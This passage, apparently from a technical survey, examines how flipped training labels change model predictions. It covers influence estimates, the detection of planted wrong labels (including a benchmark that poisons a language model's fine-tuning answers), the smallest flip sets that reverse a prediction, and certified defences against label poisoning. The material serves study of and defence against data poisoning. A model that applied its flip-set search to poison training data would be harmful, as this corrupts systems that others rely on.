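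The ratio also holds for a two-class neural network, with the gradient of the score in place of $x$, and the same identity applies to the preference pairs used to train language models. With more than two classes, there is no single ratio. Flipping a label from "cat" to "dog" adds $x$ to the gradient of the "cat" parameters and subtracts it from the gradient of the "dog" parameters, again regardless of the probabilities, while a removal affects the parameters of every class, including "truck".

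Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them is therefore a poor guide to which labels to flip. If two examples have the same removal estimate but the model gives their labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the estimated effect of flipping the second is 50 times as large. Yang and colleagues compared several rankings on movie reviews by flipping the top-ranked labels and retraining. The predicted probabilities changed more when the labels were chosen by the flip formula than when they were chosen by removal estimates or gradient similarity.

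These estimates are all first-order, and a very small model shows where that matters. A logistic regression whose only input is the constant 1 has one parameter, the score. Training it on 900 positive and 100 negative labels gives a score of $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$, which corresponds to a probability of $p = 0.9$. The Hessian is $p(1-p) = 0.09$.

| Change to the 1,000 labels | Estimated change in score | Actual change in score |
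|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 positive | −0.00111 | −0.00111 |
| Flip 1 positive | −0.0111 | −0.0111 |
| Remove 100 positives | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Flip 100 positives | −1.11 | −0.81 |
| Flip 400 positives | −4.44 | −2.20 |

For single changes, the estimates are nearly perfect, and the flip does have ten times the effect of the removal. For a hundred changes, the actual ratio is about seven. After 400 flips, the labels are evenly split and the true probability is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.10. The estimate uses a curvature of 0.09 throughout, but the actual curvature grows from 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.25 at 0.5. Each further flip therefore moves the score less, and the estimate overestimates the effect. If the labels were evenly split at the start, it would underestimate the effect.

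In a model this simple, improving the estimate takes little computation. The estimate is a single step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum, so the experimenter can recompute the gradient and Hessian at the new parameters and take another step. For the hundred flips, the first step brings the score to 1.086 and the second to 1.364, close to the true value of 1.386. However, taking these steps more or less amounts to retraining the model.

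### From removed examples to changed labels

Koh and Liang noted that their equations also apply to labels. Because a label can't change by a tiny amount, the calculation gradually moves weight from the example with its old label to the same example with the new one. They did not test this; their experiments removed examples or slightly altered training images.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to correct a model without retraining it, for instance after somebody's credit card number has slipped into the training text. A language model learns to predict each next word, so the number is part of the label as well as the input. Warnecke and colleagues apply the estimated parameter change $\Delta\theta$ to the model, rather than only using it to predict the result of retraining. One existing alternative splits the data into parts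 and trains a separate model on each, so that only the affected parts need retraining. With 20 parts, however, changes to as few as 150 examples are enough to affect all of them. For models with a strongly convex loss, which has one minimum and curves upwards in every direction, Warnecke and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between their update and retraining on the corrected data. For neural networks, they have experimental evidence but no such bound.

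The ratio $1/(1-p)$ comes from *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022). Kong and colleagues looked for harmful training examples, those whose removal should lower the loss on a clean validation set, and asked whether to delete or relabel them. A flip acts in the same direction as a removal but more strongly, so relabeling should lower the loss further. They state this as a theorem, but the proof assumes infinitesimal changes and examples that act independently, so the theorem is about the estimated effects rather than the results of retraining.

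Their results after retraining were mostly consistent with it. With logistic regression, relabelling gave a lower test loss than removal on nine of ten data sets and tied on the tenth, although many of the gaps were small. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, the loss was 0.605 after relabelling, 0.786 after removal and 0.774 with the original labels. But with a smaller network on the same images, relabelling raised the loss from 1.164 to 1.263. Kong and colleagues suggest that this network classified the images too poorly to identify the harmful ones.

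The number of relabelled examples also mattered. On two classes of handwritten digits with clean labels, relabelling the 71 most harmful of 11,684 images lowered the test loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207, but relabelling 530 raised it to 0.0903. Kong and colleagues attribute the increase to the clean training set, which has few harmful examples to find. One would also expect this result when hundreds of first-order effects are added up as if they were independent.

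Yang and colleagues provide the most direct check on flips. For each test input, they added up the estimated effects of single flips until the total was enough to reverse the prediction, then flipped those labels and retrained a logistic regression. Where the estimates implied a reversal, retraining confirmed it in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the data set. This is a strict test because the procedure stops as soon as the estimated probability crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate leaves the real prediction unreversed. However, logistic regression is a type of model that suits the estimate well.

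### Can attribution find planted wrong labels?

An experimenter who plants wrong labels can test whether an attribution method (any method that traces a model's behaviour to its training data) finds them. Koh and Liang did this in 2017 with 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or genuine. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained a logistic regression, and simulated a person checking the emails in order of priority and correcting any flipped labels. They ordered the emails by each one's estimated influence on its own loss, by the loss itself, or at random. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, checking by influence found the wrong labels soonest.

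In logistic regression, an example's influence on itself is the squared error $(1-p)^2$ times $x^\top H^{-1}x$, where $p$ is again the probability of the given label. The second factor is closely related to leverage, which may explain why ordering by self-influence works better than ordering by loss. A wrong label at a point with high leverage pulls the model towards itself, so its loss can be modest, much as the fitted line in the earlier example passed exactly through the point at 2.

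*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, includes a similar test for language models. In earlier tests, attribution methods had to find the training text behind a fact that a model had stated. Plain keyword search did very well on these tests because the right text usually shared words with the question. On one of them, it put 78% to 87% of the supporting examples among its first 50 results, depending on the language model, while no gradient-based method reached 26%. Word overlap is much less useful when the test uses planted wrong answers.

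The design had several steps:

1. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 answers, such as "Microsoft", "piano" and "Rome", from a collection of short factual questions. They set aside 10% of the questions with these answers for testing and kept the rest for training.
2. For each answer, they replaced half of the training labels with one particular wrong answer. A prompt about the country where the cheese caciocavallo originated, for example, had "Canada" as its answer instead of "Italy".
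3. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training examples, and fine-tuned three language models on them.
4. They kept the test questions to which a model gave the planted kind of wrong answer in all five of five attempts. The attribution methods then had to find the training examples responsible.

The models learned from the planted answers. The largest, Llama 3.1-8B, gave the planted answer to 43.6% of the test questions, compared with 1.9% without this training data, and its share of correct answers fell from 85.5% to 37.2%. The two smaller models gave the planted answer to only 9% and 14% of the questions.

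Jiao and colleagues scored each method by recall, the share of relevant training examples that appeared in its top 50. They also removed the ten top-ranked examples for each answer, retrained, and counted how often the models still gave the planted answer to the selected questions. EK-FAC and DataInf, two methods that approximate the inverse Hessian, were too computationally demanding for the largest model.

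| Method | Recall, 1B model | Recall, 8B model | Planted answers after removal, 1B | Planted answers after removal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.236 | 0.313 | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.552 | 0.625 | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.465 | 0.226 | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.584 | 0.626 | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| DataInf | 0.475 | – | 19.4% | – |
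| EK-FAC | 0.485 | – | 14.8% | – |

The 1B model is Llama 3.2-1B. Approximating the Hessian improved recall only slightly over the plain dot product of gradients. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradients and uses no Hessian, did better than either approximation. Each answer had about 62 altered examples on average, so average recall would be below 1 even if every example in the top 50 were an altered one.

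Methods with similar recall can differ widely when tested by retraining. On the 8B model, cosine similarity and representation similarity had almost identical recall, but removing the examples chosen by the first left 1% of the planted answers, while removing those chosen by the second left 20%. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. Jiao and colleagues selected only questions that started at 100%, so retraining with a new seed might have lowered the figure even with nothing removed. Removing ten of about 62 altered examples also seems a small change for so large a drop. The comparison doesn't include random removals, which would show how much of the drop was due to the choice of examples.

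Both tests flip labels deliberately, but neither measures how well a method predicts the effect of a flip. Koh and Liang ranked emails by influence and counted wrong labels, and Jiao and colleagues checked their rankings by removal. A method can pass by ranking the wrong labels near the top, even if its estimates of their effects are off by a factor of a hundred.

### The dispute over neural networks

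The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one. A neural network usually has many minima, and retraining on slightly different data can end up in another one, but the estimate applies only near the current parameters. If training stopped early, the average gradient was not zero, and further training would move the parameters even without a flip. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so that the Hessian has no useful inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction, but the estimates then depend on that number.

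The estimate is even less accurate when the model's predictions are confident. In logistic regression, an example contributes to the Hessian in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is less than 0.001 when the model gives its label a probability of 0.999. If a network fits nearly all of its training labels this well, its loss is very flat around its parameters, but flipping a label still changes the loss gradient by the full gradient of the score. The estimate divides this large change by a very small curvature, so it can easily be many times too large.

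Koh and Liang tested their estimates on an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had still not converged after 500,000 training steps. Using damping, they estimated how removing each of the 100 most influential training images would change a test loss, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. But they measured the actual changes by removing each image and training for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, rather than retraining from the start.

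Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates on networks of very different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Accuracy also varied with the architecture, the choice of test images, the approximation used for the inverse Hessian, and the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay, which adds curvature in every direction, seemed to help somewhat, but Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, found that this kind of regularisation does not always help.

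In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) agreed that the estimates often match retraining poorly in neural networks. They split the discrepancy into five parts, including the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters. Their main claim was that the estimates are often a good approximation to the result of a different procedure, which starts with the trained network, changes the loss on one example, and lets the network adjust while penalising large changes to its parameters and its other predictions. They named this result the proximal Bregman response function.

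The two papers disagree less about the measurements than about what influence estimates should be compared with. The reinterpretation explains why these estimates can find mislabelled examples in networks where they fail to predict the result of retraining, and it fits Koh and Liang's good result after continued training. But it is little help to someone who wants to use the estimates in place of a flipping experiment, because that experiment retrains the model from the start.

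### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* treats training as one long calculation that starts from fixed initial parameters and takes a weight for each training example as input. Every step is a known formula, so the chain rule gives the exact derivative of the final prediction with respect to every weight. The algorithm works backwards from the finished model through the training steps, reloading or recomputing the parameters at each step and adding up each weight's contribution. It doesn't need to invert a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

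*MAGIC* tests its predictions by removing random parts of the training set, retraining with every random choice fixed, and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Testing on a single seed somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which aim to predict the average over seeds, but the improvement is still very large. The predictions from *MAGIC* were also roughly the right size.

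Accuracy declined as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, because the derivative is a first-order estimate around the original data. The method also has to go through the training run again for each test input, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. For a single CIFAR-10 image this took about 15 minutes, much less than the older methods needed, but those methods take barely any longer for additional test inputs. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Many standard training routines do not, and modifying them can take some work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this ignores the influence of those first steps.

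All of these tests removed examples, as did the check in *LoRIF*, one of the recent language-model experiments. Luo and colleagues rewrote answers instead, but their comparison with random rewrites tests how well the examples were selected, not the predicted size of the effect.

Extending *MAGIC* to flips looks straightforward. The experimenter would add a copy of the example with the flipped label to the same batch, give it a weight of zero, and compute the derivative with respect to each copy's weight. The estimated effect of the flip is the derivative for the new copy minus the derivative for the old one. How accurate these estimates would be is an open question. If flips in a network have several times the effect of removals, as they do to first order whenever the model is confident of the old label, then the estimates will probably become inaccurate for much smaller sets of flips than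 of removals. Retraining on a few dozen random sets of flips, with the seed fixed, would be enough to test their accuracy for a given model.

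## How few labels must be flipped to reverse one prediction?

For the spam email with a vote of 4 to 1, the minimal flip set (the fewest labels whose reversal changes the prediction) had two members, which anyone could find by counting. For most other models, the obvious way to find it is to try every combination of labels, but this quickly becomes impossible. One collection of film reviews used below has 6,920 training examples, which give about 24 million pairs of labels. A computer that could retrain the model a thousand times a second would need less than seven hours to try all the pairs, but 21 months for all the sets of three and about $10^{21}$ years for all the sets of ten, which the experimenter would have to rule out to prove that a set of eleven is minimal.

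### When sorting is enough

The smallest set of flips is easy to find if the effects of the flips add up. In the earlier regression on five points, the prediction at 0.5 was 0.1, and the labels contributed −0.10, −0.15, −0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 to it. Flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution from the prediction. To make the prediction negative with as few flips as possible, the experimenter flips the labels in order of contribution, starting with the largest. No other set of the same size lowers the prediction further, so if flipping the $k$ labels with the largest contributions doesn't make the prediction negative, flipping any other $k$ labels won't either. In this example, flipping either the label at 1 or the label at 2 is enough.

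*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about attribution in general. Finding the most influential set of a given size takes a lot of computation, but if a set's influence is the sum of its members' influences, the experimenter can pick the examples with the highest individual influences.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use sorting for extremely wide neural networks, which behave like kernel methods. The model is regularised so strongly that the labels no longer affect how much weight each training example gets. With two classes, sorting then gives the exact minimum number of flips, and the paper also gives an efficient exact method for more classes. For networks of ordinary width, the result is approximate.

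### The greedy algorithm

In logistic regression, the weights depend on the labels, so the effects of flips add up only approximately. Yang and colleagues use this approximation to search for a flip set for each test input. They rank the training labels by the estimated effect of flipping each one, starting with the largest push towards the opposite class. They then add up the estimates until the total is enough to move the predicted probability across the classification threshold. The labels counted up to that point are the proposed flip set, which they check by retraining. If they run out of labels before reaching the threshold, the search fails.

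They tried this on loan records and four collections of text. For the texts, the model's inputs were either word counts or numerical summaries from BERT, a 2018 language model. The percentages in the table are shares of all test inputs.

| Data | Inputs | Set found | Reversal confirmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Applicant records | 61% | 49% |
| Film reviews | Word counts | 100% | 72% |
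| Film reviews | BERT | 100% | 73% |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 77% | 40% |
| Essay grades | BERT | 76% | 39% |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 99% | 87% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 99% | 86% |
| Tweets | Word counts | 100% | 75% |
| Tweets | BERT | 100% | 68% |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction". The algorithm produced a confirmed reversal for only about 40% of the test inputs in the essay data, and it proposed no set of labels to flip for 39% of the loan applicants. For the film reviews, the average set had 138.5 of the 6,920 labels, or 2.0%, so the sets cannot all have been below 2%. The body of the paper uses "usually" instead of "always", which is closer to the results.

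A failed search doesn't show that a prediction is robust. If the threshold is 0.5, flipping every training label negates a logistic regression's scores and reverses all its predictions, so some flip set always exists. The algorithm can miss it because it works with probabilities. If the model gives a test input a probability of 0.99, the score has to fall by 4.6 to bring this down to 0.5. But the probability barely responds to the score near 0.99, so a first-order estimate puts the necessary fall at about 49. The list of labels may well run out before the estimates add up to that much. This probably explains some of the failures, though the paper doesn't break them down by confidence.

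A set that fails the retraining check may also be only slightly too small. Ilyas and colleagues had this problem when they removed images instead of flipping labels. Removing the number of images they first estimated caused a misclassification in only 67% of cases. Removing 20% more images in each case raised the figure to 92%. Making the set somewhat larger should also work for flips.

### Fewer flips than removals

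Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, had already asked how few training examples must be removed to reverse a prediction. Their simpler method is the greedy algorithm above, with estimates of the effect of removing examples instead of flipping their labels. Their better method starts from the simpler method's set, updates the model's parameters as if those examples had been removed, recomputes the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the old one. It repeats these steps until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average.

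Yang and colleagues compared these methods with flips on training data without added noise. The table gives the average size of the proposed sets.

| Data | Training examples | Flips | Removals, better method | Removals, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 21,120 | 67.0 | 440.4 | 965.4 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 138.5 | 636.8 | 712.8 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49.3 | 411.6 | 768.6 |

The better removal method needed 6.6 times as many examples as flipping for the loans, 4.6 times for the film reviews and 8.3 times for hate speech. Under the first-order ratio of $1/(1-p)$, these figures correspond to probabilities $p$ between 0.78 and 0.88 for the old labels, which are plausible for models with accuracies between 79% and 89%. The match is rough because the two searches choose different examples. Removal works best on examples that the model fits badly, and choosing those narrows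 the gap between removal and flipping.

The gap should be narrower still with noisy labels, since a model trained on them is less sure of any label. Yang and colleagues did find a narrower gap when they flipped 30% of the training labels at random and then looked for sets of training examples that would change the model's wrong predictions. The better removal method needed only about twice as many examples as flipping did on all three data sets (72.6 against 34.5 for the loans).

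The film-review figure is less secure than the others. The later paper reported an average of 636.8 removals, while Yang, Jain and Wallace reported 151 with word counts and 303 with BERT, using the same method and the same number of training reviews. The averages may cover different test inputs. Removal produced a set for only 78% or 79% of the film reviews, presumably the easier ones, while flipping produced one for nearly all of them. With the earlier figures, flipping would have little or no advantage over removal on this data set.

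Removal sets also passed the retraining check more often. With the simpler method, 81% to 100% of the proposed removal sets reversed the prediction, against 51% to 87% of the proposed flip sets. Similarly, in the previous section's one-parameter model, the estimate for a hundred removals was slightly too small and the estimate for a hundred flips was much too large. With errors like these, a search that stops as soon as the estimates reach the threshold will tend to remove more examples than it needs and flip too few labels. However, the removal search found sets for only 9% to 12% of the essays.

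### Thirty-five labels out of 50,000

Influence estimates are unreliable for neural networks, so Ilyas and colleagues used a different guide to find flip sets in CIFAR-10. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. For each test image they then fitted a linear function, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training images used:

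$$\hat{m}(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j \in S'} \theta_j$$

Here $S'$ is the set of training images that a network was trained on, and the weight $\theta_j$ is the estimated contribution of image $j$ to the margin. The fit penalises large weights, so many weights are zero. Each test image has its own weights, but all of them are estimated from the same 300,000 networks.

For 300 randomly chosen test images, they used these weights to choose which labels to flip in the mislabelling experiment described earlier. They then interpolated between sets of different sizes to estimate how many flips would bring the average margin to zero. For half of the test images, at most 35 flips, or 0.07% of the training labels, were enough.

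In the matching removal experiment, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to reverse the prediction for half of the test images, according to the paper's results section, or fewer than 200 according to its introduction. Either way, removal took roughly six or seven times as many images as relabeling. Under the first-order formula, the gap would be much larger, because a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly gives them probabilities close to 1. But that formula describes removing a single example while all similar ones stay in the data. When a whole group of similar images is removed, each one matters more because the others are gone too.

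These figures are upper bounds on the size of the minimal flip set, because the search tried only the images at the top of the datamodel's ranking and could have missed a smaller set. The datamodel was fitted to networks trained on correctly labelled subsets, so its weights describe the effect of including an image, not of mislabelling it. The figures could also be too low, because an average margin below zero does not guarantee that most networks misclassify the image, and the check that led to the extra 20% covered only the removal sets.

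*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a method that needs much less compute to choose which labels to flip. It used a single network that had learned to represent images without labels, and flipped the labels of the training images in the same class that looked most similar to the test image. Fewer than 30 flips reversed the prediction for 47% of the test images. The share was 50% with the published datamodels, so the original result held up well, and 20% with TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method.

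For 32 of the 100 images, choosing by similarity gave a smaller flip set than the datamodels did, so the datamodel sets were probably not minimal, at least for these images. For removals, the full datamodels did better than similarity. This makes some sense, because removing images, unlike flipping their labels, reverses the prediction only if the network needed those images.

### What a small flip set can mean

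A prediction that a few flips can reverse seems fragile. Yang and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the size of the smallest set of labels that must be flipped, and by this measure their models with BERT inputs were usually more robust than those with word counts. The size of this set depends on the training procedure as well as the data, since stronger regularisation reduces the weight of every label. Some of the strongly regularised wide networks of Mohgaonkar and colleagues classify certain CIFAR-10 images correctly no matter which 1,000 labels an attacker flips. Ilyas and colleagues used different inputs and a different kind of network, so the gap between 35 and 1,000 has several causes, but it shows that the images alone don't determine how many flips it takes to reverse a prediction.

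A small flip set may instead mean that the test image has a near-duplicate in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators the CIFAR-10 test images next to the training images that the datamodels linked to them. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half of the annotators picked out a training image of the same scene. If a test photograph shows the same car as a training photograph, the network may be more or less copying the label, and flipping that label could be enough to change the prediction. The prediction is then fragile because the test image leaked into the training set, and a correct answer is weak evidence of how the network handles new images. Looking at the images in the flip set would usually reveal the duplicate.

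The labels in a flip set may also be wrong, as in the earlier hate-speech example, where the set was a single planted wrong label. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Flipped training labels stood out by their estimated influence on misclassified test images, while most correct labels reduced the error on those images.

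However, the experiment with 30% random flips shows that membership in a flip set is weak evidence against a label. If the search mainly picked out wrong labels, they should make up far more than 30% of the sets. On average they made up 34% for the loans, 38% for the film reviews and 87% for hate speech. The hate speech figure is high largely because only 11% of the sentences were hateful to begin with. Flipping 30% of the labels at random moves so many harmless sentences into the hateful class that about 78% of the "hate speech" labels are wrong. A search that picked "hate speech" labels without regard to their correctness would therefore score almost as well. The algorithm looks for labels that strongly affect one prediction, and these include correct labels.

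### Confident predictions with small flip sets

In both papers on text classification, the model's probability for a prediction was related to how easily the prediction could be reversed, closely in some data sets and loosely in others. Both papers also include test inputs for which the model was confident even though a small set of training examples could change its answer.

A prediction far from zero can take fewer flips to reverse than one close to zero, as a weighted sum of labels shows. Suppose a prediction of 0.8 comes from four training examples, all labelled +1 and each with a weight of 0.2. Each flip lowers the prediction by 0.4, so three flips make it negative. Another prediction is only 0.2, but it comes from a hundred examples with a weight of 0.01 each, 60 of them labelled +1 and 40 labelled −1. Each flip lowers this prediction by 0.02, so it takes eleven to make it negative.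 The first prediction is much easier to reverse because it depends on only a few labels, which all agree. The same may be true of the prediction for a sentence containing a word that occurs in only a handful of training sentences.

So the size of the flip set does add information. The published plots may make the two measures look more alike than they are, because the plots show the algorithm's estimate of the number of flips. Working with probabilities inflates this estimate for confident predictions, as in the example with a probability of 0.99.

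### Contesting an automated decision

Both papers suggest that people could use these sets to challenge decisions about themselves. Yang, Jain and Wallace give the example of a student essay about a brave cyclist that deserved an A but got a lower grade from the model. Removing one training essay, which discussed the mood of a memoir, would have changed the grade to an A. The student could argue that the training essay has no bearing on theirs. If the set contained labels to flip instead, the person would argue that those labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues imagine a banned social-media user arguing that posts in the training data were mislabelled.

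The proposal's weakness is that a flip set does not show whether its labels are right. Flipping enough labels reverses any decision, including a correct one, so anyone challenging a decision must also show that the labels in the set are mistaken. A small set helps only because a person can check one label or ten but not several hundred. Yang and colleagues also warn that someone could misuse the method by mislabelling good training data to overturn a fair decision.

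There may also be several minimal sets. In the nearest-neighbour example, flipping the labels of any two of the four spam neighbours reverses the prediction, so there are six minimal sets. A person contesting a decision would naturally pick the set with the most doubtful labels, and the model's operator could answer with another set whose labels are all sound. Yang, Jain and Wallace raise this problem, and add that if training is random, the set may depend on the seed. A network might then grant a loan after one retraining and refuse it after the next on the same labels, so the applicant would need to show that the corrected labels change the decision in most runs.

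A fairer procedure would be to mix the disputed examples with others, so that the people relabeling them can't tell which are disputed, and not to tell them which answer helps the applicant. If they reject the old labels, the operator retrains on the corrected data. The decision might still stay the same, since retraining failed to reverse the prediction for 13% to 49% of the proposed sets even when every label in them was flipped.

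## How many flipped labels is a prediction guaranteed to survive?

A search for a flip set can give only an upper bound on the size of the minimal flip set. A failed search doesn't show that a prediction is robust, because the algorithm may have missed a set that works.

A certificate is a proof that the retrained model will make the same prediction on one input, no matter which $r$ or fewer training labels somebody flips. The number $r$ is the certified radius. For the spam email with a vote of 4 to 1, the formula from Jia and colleagues gives a radius of 1. The minimal flip set has two members, so this certificate is exact. Other certificates give only a lower bound, and the prediction may survive many more flips. If the certified radius is 20 and a search finds a flip set of 50, the minimal flip set has between 21 and 50 members.

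The difference matters when comparing models. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lower bound can be close to the true value for one model and far below it for another. A model may therefore have a larger certified radius only because its robustness is easier to prove.

A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is right. If a model classifies every photograph as a cat regardless of its training labels, its predictions survive any number of flips. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at $r$ flips, the share of test inputs whose predictions are correct and provably survive $r$ flips. Certified accuracy is calculated as if an attacker could flip a different set of $r$ labels for each test input. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them, so the accuracy under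 a single attack can be higher.

### Linear models with wrong labels

When a prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the labels, as with the hat matrix, sorting the labels by their contributions gives the exact certified radius. In the earlier regression on five points, the prediction at −2 is −1.4, and the labels contribute −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and −0.2 to it. Flipping the label at −2 raises the prediction by 1.2, to −0.2, which is still negative. No other single flip raises it as much, so the prediction survives any one flip. Flipping the label at −1 as well raises it to 0.6, so the radius is exactly 1. The prediction at 0.5 has a radius of zero because a single flip could reverse it.

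Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, apply this calculation to ordinary mistakes and social bias as well as deliberate attacks. They treat the available training set as one of many that people could plausibly have collected, and they call the resulting uncertainty about the model and its predictions dataset multiplicity. For labels, they define the plausible training sets by how many labels may be wrong, how far each label may be from the truth, and which examples may have wrong labels.

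Someone who checks a sample of emails by hand might conclude that up to 2% of the spam labels are wrong. The first setting is then 2% of the training set, each label can flip to the other class, and every email is a candidate. A company that predicts salaries from its current payroll might suspect that it underpays women by up to $10,000 each. Then the number of wrong labels has no limit, each may be up to $10,000 too low, and only women's salaries can change.

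For each label that may be wrong, the algorithm calculates the most that a permitted change could add to the prediction. It then sorts these amounts and makes the changes that add the most, up to the limit. Doing the same for decreases gives the exact range of possible predictions. A label can have a negative weight, so raising one woman's recorded salary may lower the prediction for somebody else. In an illustration by Meyer and colleagues, a predicted salary of $73,000 could have been anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000.

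Restricting the errors to certain examples can change the answer completely. If only the labels at 0, 1 and 2 could be wrong in the five-point regression, flipping all of them would raise the prediction at −2 to at most −0.6, so the prediction would survive any combination of these errors. The restriction makes the guarantee more useful but also easier to dispute. For example, a company could describe the same pay gap as men being overpaid by up to $10,000, which gives a different set of plausible payrolls. In experiments on real data, Meyer and colleagues found that plausible label errors could change the predictions for many test inputs. The choice of settings affected which inputs these were and whether some demographic groups fared worse than others.

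Such a certificate could settle some of the disputes over automated decisions described earlier. If a loan refusal survives every plausible set of label errors, the applicant can't overturn it by showing that a few labels were wrong, though the model may be unfair for other reasons. Otherwise, the lender has a reason to let a person review the case.

### Training on random flips

Most models are not fixed weighted sums of their labels. Randomised smoothing gets around this by replacing the model with a vote among many models trained on noisy labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it from work on attacks that alter the input at test time. In principle, the procedure for two classes is as follows:

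1. Flip each training label independently with probability $q$, train a model on the result, and record its prediction for the input in question.
2. Repeat this for every possible pattern of random flips, counting each prediction in proportion to the probability of its pattern. The class with the larger share $p$ of this vote is the smoothed model's prediction.
3. Certify the prediction for up to $r$ flips, where

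$$r \le \frac{1}{2(1-2q)} \cdot \frac{-\ln\left[4p(1-p)\right]}{\ln\left[(1-q)/q\right]}$$

The guarantee works because the random flips partly mask an attacker's flips. If an attacker flips ten labels before the noise is added, any particular noisy training set could still have come from the original labels, with a somewhat different probability. The two distributions over noisy training sets therefore overlap, so the vote can't change by much. The formula measures the difference between the distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here grows in proportion to the number of flips.

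The table gives the radius for a few values of $p$ and $q$.

| Winning share of the vote | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.3$ | $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.999999 | 3 | 18 | 76 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote. But it also makes the models worse and the vote closer, so the best $q$ depends on the data.

The table also shows why nobody can do this by training many models and counting their votes. To certify 100 flips at $q = 0.1$, the losing class's share of the vote would have to be about $10^{-153}$, which no feasible number of training runs could establish. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use only least-squares classifiers on fixed features. The prediction is then a weighted sum of independently flipped labels, and the Chernoff inequality limits how often such a sum can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. They calculate this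 limit directly and use it in place of the losing share, so the guarantee needs no sampling and takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

The result is only a lower bound, partly because the formula is loose. A more laborious count of the possible flip patterns certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote. The guarantee also has a small gap. Rosenfeld and colleagues set the regularisation strength using a noise estimate that depends on the labels, but the calculation treats it as fixed. Strictly, the guarantee therefore covers only flips that don't change the regularisation strength.

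They tested the method on photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training images and features from a network trained without images of either animal. A fairly crude attack could reverse more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions with at most 23 flips per test image. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips and stayed above 50% until an attacker could flip more than 5% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips. Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy moderately on handwritten ones and sevens, from 99.1% for an undefended classifier to 94.5%.

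A two-class least-squares model, however, needs no smoothing to have a certificate. If the features and regularisation are fixed, the sorting method gives its exact radius without random flips or the Chernoff inequality. Smoothing produces a different model, which may or may not be more robust, and a comparison of the two would need to use the exact radius for the unsmoothed model.

Later work extends smoothing beyond labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers an attacker who can change some training labels, alter the corresponding inputs by a limited amount, and alter the test input. The defence trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to whatever the attacker might have changed. Earlier methods needed a new proof for each combination of attack and noise. Rose and Oprea instead bound the divergence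 for each source of noise and combine the bounds by general rules, which reproduce several earlier certificates as special cases. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, gives similar guarantees.

### Giving each label to one sub-model

Partition aggregation uses a simpler argument and works with ordinary deep networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training labels into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each part, and lets the sub-models vote. A flipped label belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote.

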